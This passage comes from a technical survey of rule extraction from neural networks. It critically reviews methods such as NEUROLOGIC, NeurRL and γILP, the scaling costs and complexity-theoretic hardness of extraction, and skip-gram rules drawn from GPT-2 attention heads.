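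The rules agreed with VGG16 on 99.60% of 1,998 images, with AlexNet on 99.05% and with ResNeXt on 99.75%. The 100 training examples came from the same test set, but this makes little difference. VGG16 and its rule disagreed on only eight images, so leaving out those 100 could lower its agreement to 99.58% at worst.

A bigger problem is that the task was easy for the networks. Since each network was right more than 99% of the time, any correct definition of a face would agree with it more than 99% of the time, even one written by somebody who had never seen the network. The fidelity therefore doesn't show that VGG16 compares the positions of the nose and the mouth.

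The rule also mentions only one part above the nose. This is enough in the Picasso images, because once the nose and mouth are in place, only the eye positions are left for the eyes. To test whether the network checks both eyes, we would need images outside the dataset, such as a face with one eye moved to the chin.

Rabold and colleagues acknowledge that the chosen concepts may not match the features the network uses to decide. If a classifier can find noses from a hidden layer's activations, that layer contains the information, but later layers might not use it. One could test this by altering the activations that encode the nose's position and checking whether the network's answer changes as the rule predicts.

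### NEUROLOGIC: a quantifier over whole inputs

Geng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks*, start from the network's own units, as the layerwise method did, but use only those that help to distinguish one class from the others. Their method, NEUROLOGIC, takes these steps for each class:

1. In a chosen layer, find the units that are active for nearly all inputs of the class (at least 95%, for example) and aren't shared with other classes.
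2. In the layer before, find the units that contribute most to these, on average.
3. Give each contributing unit the threshold with the highest purity. Purity is the share of the class's inputs at or above the threshold plus the share of other inputs below it, so a useless threshold scores 1 and a perfect one scores 2.
4. Treat each of these units as a predicate. P₁(x) is true if unit 1 reaches its threshold on input x.
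5. Run the inputs of the class through the network, record which predicates are true for each, and join the different patterns with "or".

Suppose there are four predicates, and the inputs of class c produce three patterns: all four true, all but P₄, and all but P₃. The rule is then

∀x [(P₁ ∧ P₂ ∧ P₃ ∧ P₄) ∨ (P₁ ∧ P₂ ∧ P₃ ∧ ¬P₄) ∨ (P₁ ∧ P₂ ∧ ¬P₃ ∧ P₄) ⇒ Label = c]

where every predicate applies to x. It simplifies to "P₁ and P₂, and at least one of P₃ and P₄".

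Geng and colleagues call this first-order logic, and the notation is first-order, but the rule isn't relational. Every predicate has the same single argument, x, which stands for the whole input, so deleting x would remove only the statement that the rule applies to every input. The same is true of any tree that TREPAN extracts. No variable stands for a part of the image, and no predicate connects two parts. NEUROLOGIC's rules are therefore propositional rules with a quantifier in front, and McCarthy's complaint about "unary" pattern recognition fully applies to them.

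To name a predicate in an image classifier, the researchers find the region of the image where the hidden unit responds most strongly and cover it. If the predicate switches from true to false, the region matters. A person then looks at such regions from many images and decides what they have in common. For ResNet, this produced a rule that recognises a dog by parts such as its nose, legs and ears. The rule doesn't specify how the parts are arranged. If the rule describes ResNet correctly, ResNet should still classify a Picasso-style dog with its ears below its legs as a dog, which would be easy to check.

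They also applied NEUROLOGIC to DistilBERT, a small language model used to sort tweets by emotion. The rules were 80.58% accurate and the network 80.59%, but the two could disagree on up to 39% of tweets.

Here the naming procedure hides one word at a time. If a predicate changes, the program records the word and a template such as "after the subject" or "at the start". The first layer's most selective units respond to words like "you", "is" and "it", while the last layer's words for joy include "laughter", "hilarious" and "smiling". The highest purity rises from 1.23 in the first layer to 1.85 in the last. Some names have very little evidence. The only name listed for the fifth layer's purest unit is "today" at the start of a tweet, and it is based on a single change.

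### NeurRL: patterns in a sequence

Differentiable rule learners can also work on raw data. Differentiable ILP needed a separate, pretrained network to turn an image into a label before it could learn rules. In *Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs*, Gao, Inoue and colleagues (2026) built NeurRL, which learns rules from signals such as heartbeats. It finds its own predicates and needs labels only for whole signals.

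NeurRL cuts a signal into short overlapping pieces and groups them into clusters by shape. Each cluster becomes a predicate, such as `pattern_2`. NeurRL also divides the signal into regions, such as `region_1`. The rule-learning part looks for combinations of patterns and regions that predict the class. Training adjusts the clusters and the rules together, so an error in the predicted class can change the clusters that define the patterns.

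One rule for heartbeat recordings is

`positive ← pattern_2(X), region_1(X), pattern_1(Y), region_2(Y)`

Here X and Y are pieces of the signal. The rule means that the signal falls between time points 15 and 25 and rises between 30 and 40. Of the recordings that satisfy it, 83% are positive, and they include 89% of all positive recordings.

Unlike NEUROLOGIC's x, X and Y stand for parts of an input, but no literal contains both of them. Each pair of literals is equivalent to one true-or-false column, such as "pattern 2 occurs in region 1". With 5 patterns and 10 regions, the rules are propositional over 50 such columns. Expressing that a fall comes just before a rise anywhere in the signal would take nine NeurRL rules, one for each pair of neighbouring regions. With a predicate `just_before(X, Y)`, it would take one rule.

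The units that represent "and" are also imprecise. Each unit's weights add up to 1, and if the weighted sum of its inputs is s, the unit outputs 2s − 1 or 0, whichever is greater. Suppose the conditions are equally weighted. If one of two conditions is true, the output is correctly 0, but if three of four are true, it is 0.5, and if nine of ten are true, it is 0.8. The network therefore responds more to cases that a rule excludes as the rule gets longer.

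On 13 standard collections of time series, the extracted rules averaged 84.2% accuracy and the network 89.1% (though its 13 printed results average 89.8%). SSSL, an earlier method that learns typical shapes, averaged 85.9%. The gap between the rules and the network was largest on one of the lightning datasets, at 73.7% against 87.8%, so their predictions differed on at least 14% of its cases. The rules' accuracy may be somewhat overstated, because Gao and colleagues describe choosing which rules to keep by their precision on the test data.

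### γILP: images as constants

*Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (Gao, Soldà and colleagues, 2026) presents γILP, the successor to NeurRL, which can use real relations and treats each image as a constant. In one set of tasks, the user supplies facts such as `succ(image1, image2)`, which means that the digit in the second image is one more than the digit in the first. The facts use different pictures of the same digit, and the system gets no labels showing which digit is in each picture, so it has to group the pictures into ten clusters while it learns the rules.

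For a sequence of digits that runs 0, 5, 1, 5, 2, 5, 3, 5 and so on, γILP learned this rule about the images in odd positions:

`target(X) ← succ(X, Y), before_2(X, Y), target(Y)`

It means that the digit two places later is one higher, and it connects X and Y by two relations. The system found complete rules for predecessor, odd, even and less-than, four of the six arithmetic tasks. It failed on multiples of three and multiples of five, whose rules need four and six variables respectively. GPT-5, a general-purpose language model, found complete rules for all six tasks from the same kind of facts.

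The user still has to name the relations in these tasks, but in another set γILP has to invent them. It receives labelled Kandinsky patterns, pictures of coloured circles, squares and triangles, but no facts about the shapes. In the "two-pair" task, a picture is positive if it contains two separate pairs of matching shapes, one pair in the same colour and the other in different colours.

γILP clusters the shapes and learns rules with placeholders, such as `positive ← p(V, R)`, where V and R are clusters. A language model then looks at sample shapes from each cluster and proposes a meaning for p. For one rule it proposed "same shape (triangle) with different colors", and for another the same with circles. The final step merges the two into a general rule:

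`positive ← same_shape_and_different_color(X, Y)`

The network didn't compute a relation here, although p(V, R) looks like an invented one. Under the paper's definition, p(V, R) is true whenever the picture contains at least one shape from each cluster. If V holds red triangles and R yellow ones, p(V, R) just means "there is a red triangle and there is a yellow triangle", which is two propositional columns joined by "and". The language model added the idea that the shapes match and the colours differ, as well as the extension to squares, which appear in neither of the merged rules.

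The scores fit this reading:

| Task | γILP | RIPPER on the same kind of clusters |
|---|---|---|
| At least one red shape | 100% | 100% |
| At least one triangle | 100% | 100% |
| Two-pair | 75% | 70% |

The propositional learner RIPPER matched γILP on two tasks and nearly matched it on the third, where γILP scored 75%. The researchers say each test set had 30 pictures, but no number of correct answers out of 30 rounds to 75%. If the test sets had 20 pictures, as in the paper's appendix, γILP would have got 15 right, one more than RIPPER. The researchers also report the best of ten runs. Guessing on 20 pictures would have about a 19% chance of reaching 75% at least once in ten runs.

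### A rule is only as good as its names

Suppose a hidden unit responds to any dark round spot, and someone names it `eye`. A rule that uses this unit may have perfect fidelity and still mislead readers, who won't expect the unit to respond to coat buttons too. This objection applies to every system in this section, because the networks supply only numbers and the names must come from elsewhere.

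Gao and colleagues had three language models name the same γILP cluster and counted their answers as the same. GPT-5 labeled all the shapes as triangles, Gemini 2.5 Pro as isosceles triangles, and GPT-o3 as triangles pointing upward. All three labels fit the cluster, but they lead to different predictions for a scalene triangle or one that points down, and fitting the samples doesn't show which is right.

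Covering part of the input, as NEUROLOGIC does, is better evidence because it shows that the region affects the predicate. The name could still be wrong, since covering a button would also switch off a unit that detects dark spots. NeurRL's patterns are easier to check because a reader can plot the pieces of signal in a cluster and see whether they rise or fall.

For a stricter check, researchers could ask people who know only the name to label new images, then compare their labels with the predicate's values. This would measure the fidelity of the name separately from that of the rule. Both matter because the errors accumulate. If a rule has three conditions, and each name independently matches its predicate on 90% of images, all three match on only about 73%.

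Rabold and colleagues came closest to this by comparing the regions their concept classifiers predicted with marked regions in 48 new images per concept. For noses in AlexNet, the overlap was only 23% of the combined area of the two regions. They attribute such low figures partly to the coarse resolution of the hidden layers. The spatial facts require only that a region's centre be in about the right place, which is possible even when the region itself is rough.

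Relations may be harder to name than parts. *Concept-RuleNet* (2025) uses a model trained on images and text to find symbols for its rules, but notes that such models are less effective at identifying complex relationships than attributes, which they identify well. Rabold and colleagues avoided the problem by defining `top_of` with a formula, so its meaning is exact once the centres are known. But this works only for relations that someone has defined, and a network may rely on others.

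## The cost of extraction as data and networks grow

As data and networks grow, four steps of extraction can require a lot of computation: turning relational data into columns, searching through possible clauses, working out what the network does, and writing the rules down. A shortcut for one step often doesn't reduce the work in the others.

### Columns multiply with every step

A bottom clause describes an example by following links from one object to the next. If each object has k links to new objects, going d steps out collects up to

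k + k² + … + k^d

literals. With five links per person, that is 5 literals after one step, 30 after two, 155 after three and 780 after four. Each relation that the user allows raises k, and so does a higher recall, the limit on matching facts per search. These literals describe only one example, and further examples can add columns of their own. BCP's one-literal columns have a ceiling of p × v² for p two-place predicates and v variable letters, which is 25,000 for 10 predicates and 50 letters.

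França and colleagues used mRMR to remove columns from a finished table. In *Towards Robust Neurosymbolic Relational Learning*, Luca, Paes and colleagues (2025) tried to create fewer columns by making bottom clauses for only a random sample of the training examples. They considered the network's training time negligible compared with the time needed to make the clauses.

The researchers tested CILP++ on five datasets, using semi-propositionalised columns and an ordinary network with one hidden layer of 100 units. The network had to predict which actors worked under which directors (IMDB), which venue names mean the same conference (Cora), who advises which student (UWCSE) and which class a protein belongs to (Yeast). In two separate tasks from NELL, it had to predict which sport a team plays and which sector a company belongs to. They sampled 1%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of the training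 examples, compared the results with those for the full set, and averaged five runs.

The scores below are AUC ROC, the probability that the network ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing would score 0.5. In each cell, the first figure is for a sample of the examples and the second is for all of them. The sample is 50% of the examples, except in the last column, which uses the sampling rate that did best on the validation data.

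| Task | Columns | Time to make clauses | Validation score | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 27 → 47 | 0.58 s → 0.76 s | 0.934 → 0.934 | 0.807 (50%) → 0.822 |
| UWCSE | 350 → 555 | 1.20 s → 1.95 s | 0.910 → 0.732 | 0.483 (50%) → 0.394 |
| Cora | 2,411 → 4,136 | 228 s → 449 s | 0.404 → 0.714 | 0.538 (5%) → 0.649 |
| Yeast | 394 → 636 | 12 s → 23 s | 0.482 → 0.872 | 0.555 (40%) → 0.841 |
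| NELL Sports | 3,023 → 4,731 | 64 min → 112 min | 0.728 → 0.808 | 0.675 (40%) → 0.814 |
| NELL Finances | 243 → 323 | 2.7 s → 4.9 s | 0.548 → 0.557 | 0.565 (50%) → 0.803 |

Luca and colleagues conclude that sampling is competitive on most tasks, with the best results when it cuts the examples by up to 50%. The validation scores for IMDB and UWCSE support this, but the test scores mostly don't. Sampling was significantly worse on Cora, Yeast and NELL Finances, and on UWCSE both networks did worse than guessing. The score for NELL Sports fell by 0.139, which they mark as not significant in their table but count as a loss in their text. The remaining task is IMDB, where generating all the clauses takes less than a second. They report that sampling saves over 70% of the time there, but their figures give 24%. On NELL Sports, the only task where generating the clauses takes long, a 40% sample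 cut the time from 112 minutes to 37, but the network became much less accurate at ranking.

The researchers also report the area under the precision-recall curve. This measure is harder to trust here because its best validation result on NELL Finances came from a 1% sample with only two columns, where the network's AUC ROC was exactly 0.5.

Luca and colleagues measured only classification and extracted no rules, so the effect of sampling on rules is unknown. There is reason to expect some harm, because a rule can mention only features that appear in the sample. If a feature occurs in two training examples, a 50% sample misses it about a quarter of the time. Losing that feature may barely affect classification, but it would matter to a reader who wants to know about exceptions.

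### Longer bodies, more clauses

A learner that searches for clauses directly must choose among combinations of literals. With p two-place predicates and v variables, there are pv² possible literals and C(pv², n) clause bodies with n different literals. In the table, v increases by one with each extra literal.

| Literals in the body | Variables | Bodies, 2 predicates | Bodies, 10 predicates |
|---|---|---|---|
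| 2 | 3 | 153 | 4,005 |
| 3 | 4 | 4,960 | 669,920 |
| 4 | 5 | 230,300 | 158,882,750 |

Some of these bodies differ only in the names of their extra variables, but merging them would shrink the numbers in the last row by a factor of six at most. Differentiable ILP gives a weight to every pair of clauses, so it would need about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ weights for the bottom-right cell. Neural-LP avoids this growth by weighting the steps of a chain instead.

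### Queries and combinations of units

Lehmann's exact method tries every set of facts as an input. With r two-place relations and n people, there are rn² possible facts and therefore 2^(rn²) sets. For the two relations `mother` and `wife`, that is 262,144 sets with three people, about 4.3 billion with four and about 10¹⁵ with five.

Decompositional extraction has a similar problem, because a unit with n binary inputs has 2ⁿ combinations to search. *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (2011) gives Towell and Shavlik's SUBSET algorithm as an example of this exponential search. Their later m-of-n extractor groups similar weights. Suppose a unit has 20 inputs in three groups of 7, 7 and 6, with equal weights within each group. Only the number of active inputs in each group matters, so there are 8 × 8 × 7 = 448 cases to check instead of more than a million. *Demystifying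 Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (2020) reports that in 2000 Tsukimoto reduced the running time of KT, another exponential algorithm, to polynomial.

d'Avila Garcez and colleagues still judge that combinatorial extraction does not scale to current networks. They say researchers paid it less attention until they began to extract rules from single modules or layers. In deep belief networks, which are trained one layer at a time, this was fast and effective for the first layer but lost accuracy in higher ones.

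### Rules too long to write down

An extractor can run quickly and still produce rules that are too long to read. Odense and d'Avila Garcez base their complexity scores on the number of literals, which is m × "n choose m" for an m-of-n test. A 5-of-10 test therefore has 1,260 literals, and a 10-of-20 test has 1,847,560. The m-of-n notation avoids writing them all out, but not every function has such a notation.

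A network with a single hidden layer of n threshold units can output "yes" when an odd number of its n inputs are true. Changing any one input changes the answer, so every rule has to mention every input, and a complete set needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ rules. With 20 inputs, that is 524,288 rules of 20 literals each. A better search would not shorten the list, because its length comes from the language of the rules.

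Adding background knowledge can enrich the language. If we know that sparrows, robins and finches are birds, one rule about birds can replace three. *Propositional Rule Extraction from Neural Networks under Background Knowledge* (2017) finds that such knowledge often allows simpler rules that still match the network exactly. However, a network that would otherwise have a unique smallest rule set may then have several.

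### What the hardness results prove

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for a large family of problems that probably have none. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, credits Golea (1996) with showing that extracting rules from a trained network is NP-hard "in many cases". Zhou does not list the cases, but adds that the same holds for extracting rules directly from data, so skipping the network does not generally avoid the difficulty.

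Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, give results for specific models with true-or-false inputs. They compare decision trees, single threshold units and networks of ReLU units. Their questions are about explaining individual predictions, but we can restate three of them as questions about propositional rules:

| Question | Decision tree | Single unit | ReLU network |
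|---|---|---|---|
| Is this rule sound? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Does this input have a sound rule with at most k conditions? | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many of the inputs that a rule covers get the answer "yes"? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial" means the time grows at most as a fixed power of the model's size. A coNP-complete problem is as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution, and a #P-complete problem is as hard as counting the solutions. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would probably remain hard even if any NP problem could be solved instantly. Finding the shortest rules is hard even for decision trees, which people usually regard as readable.

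The entries in the last column follow from the fact that ReLU units can imitate logic gates. For inputs of 0 and 1, ReLU(1 − x) computes "not x" and ReLU(x + y − 1) computes "x and y". A network can therefore encode any logical puzzle and output 1 exactly when its input is a solution. The rule "the output is always 0" is sound for this network only if the puzzle has no solution, so a fast way to check such rules would also be a fast way to decide whether any puzzle has a solution.

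These results already hold for networks with a small, fixed number of layers, so Barceló and colleagues needed a finer measure of difficulty to separate shallow networks from deep ones. They showed, under standard assumptions and a limit on the precision of the weights, that finding the smallest change to an input that flips the network's answer is harder for networks with 36 layers than for those with 6.

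*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) extended the result on checking rules to ReLU networks with real-valued inputs, and to m-of-n and oblique rules. Checking is coNP-complete in each case. Wurm describes the work as the first attempt at verifying extracted rules, but the first row of the table above is an earlier example, and the Oxford researchers had been checking rules for GNNs since 2022. The Oxford check for max aggregation takes only one run of the network because the researchers rule out negative weights, without which a network can't compute "not".

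Wurm also proved that no finite set of these rules can determine a ReLU network's numerical output everywhere, unless the output is constant. For example, suppose a network outputs its input x. One rule could be that the output lies between 0 and 1 whenever x does. Many other networks also satisfy that rule, and adding finitely many narrower rules restricts the possible outputs further but still doesn't determine them everywhere. The theorem doesn't apply to a network that outputs a class, because finitely many flat boundaries separate the classes and oblique rules can describe those boundaries.

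### Why approximation can still work

These proofs concern the worst possible network of a given size. A network trained on medical records is unlikely to encode a difficult logical puzzle, and Barceló and colleagues list this worst-case focus as a limitation of their work.

The proofs also assume that answers must be exact. If a rule is wrong on more than 1% of the inputs it covers, testing it on 299 random covered inputs will reveal an error with at least 95% probability, however many columns the table has. Craven and Shavlik could therefore extract useful trees by sampling, without solving an NP-hard problem. But sampling can't distinguish a sound rule from one with a single exception in a billion inputs. It also works poorly when the network rarely answers "yes", as in most relational data. Barceló and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, no fast method can reliably estimate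 how many inputs a ReLU network answers "yes" to within a small percentage of the true number.

Some exact questions become easy if they concern only a fixed dataset. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, look for a set of features that is enough to predict the model's answers on average. For example, suppose an alarm sounds when there is smoke or heat, each present half the time and independent of the other. The alarm gives the same answer in two random situations 62.5% of the time. If both situations agree about smoke, this rises to 75%. Bassan and colleagues proved that adding a feature to the set never lowers this average.

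A simple procedure therefore works: start with all the features, and keep removing one for as long as the average stays above the target. With 100 features this takes at most 5,050 evaluations. When no single feature can go, no group of features can go either. (The printed algorithm stops as soon as any one removal would fall below the target, which is too early, but the accompanying text describes the correct condition.)

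Explaining one prediction is harder, because an extra fact can make the prediction seem less likely. For example, the alarm sounds when there is heat but no smoke. The chance of an alarm is 75% if nothing is known about the situation, but 50% if all we know is that there is no smoke. Bassan and colleagues proved that finding a minimal explanation of a single prediction remains NP-hard for neural networks, even on a fixed dataset.

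The method returns a list of features, not rules, so an extractor could use it to decide which columns to keep. The fixed dataset is also a weakness, because if every patient in the records has a different date of birth, that date alone identifies the patient and therefore predicts every answer in those records perfectly.

### Rules from a language model

The four costs all apply to transformers, the networks behind current language models. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) extracted rules from GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters, one attention head at a time. A head combines information from earlier words with the current word. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to split its inputs and outputs into features that are active on only some texts.

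Most of their rules are skip-grams, such as "a Canadian city, then later the word 'speaks', promotes 'English'". We can write this as a clause whose variables stand for positions in the text:

`english(T) ← speaks(T), canadian_city(I), earlier(I, T)`

The clause goes beyond a propositional rule because it has a local variable and a relation. But its only relation, `earlier`, connects positions in a text rather than the people or things the text describes. A rule about mothers-in-law would need relations between people.

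The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of input features, so 20,000 features would give 400 million pairs. Friedman and colleagues kept the 100 earlier-word features that most promote an output feature and, for each of these, the 100 current-word features that attend to it most. They then ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs.

About 100 skip-grams per feature were enough to describe most output features well, though results were poorer in later layers. The sample covered 100 features from each of the model's 144 heads, so at that rate the sample alone would need about 1.4 million rules.

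The test was also fairly easy because it used the 100 texts that activated each feature most strongly and 100 that didn't activate it at all. Suppose a rule matches 90% of the active texts and 10% of the inactive ones. Its precision is 90% on a balanced test like this one, but only about 8% on ordinary text if the feature is active on 1% of it.

Skip-grams also can't describe everything the heads do. One feature responds to the end of a web address, unless "twitter" appears earlier in the text. Describing it takes a rule with negation, which is easy to overlook when studying only the texts that activate the feature. Friedman and colleagues confirmed such effects by showing that adding the distracting word to texts weakened the response. Other features depend on how often a word occurs, so describing them requires rules that include counts.

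These rules describe features of separate heads, not the whole model. The researchers left three tasks for future work: combining heads, following features from layer to layer, and including the feed-forward layers between them. The TREPAC trees for BERT and RoBERTa did describe complete input-output behaviour, but only for one choice between two words, and in propositional rules.

Asking a language model for its rules takes much less work, but it isn't extraction from the network, because the stated rule may not be the one the model follows. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025), a language model tried to work out hidden rules from examples. When those rules were first-order, none of its final answers used first-order logic or was equivalent to the right rule. That result is already out of date as a measure of ability, since GPT-5 wrote complete first-order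 rules for all six arithmetic tasks in the γILP experiments. But those rules described the data and don't show how GPT-5 found them.
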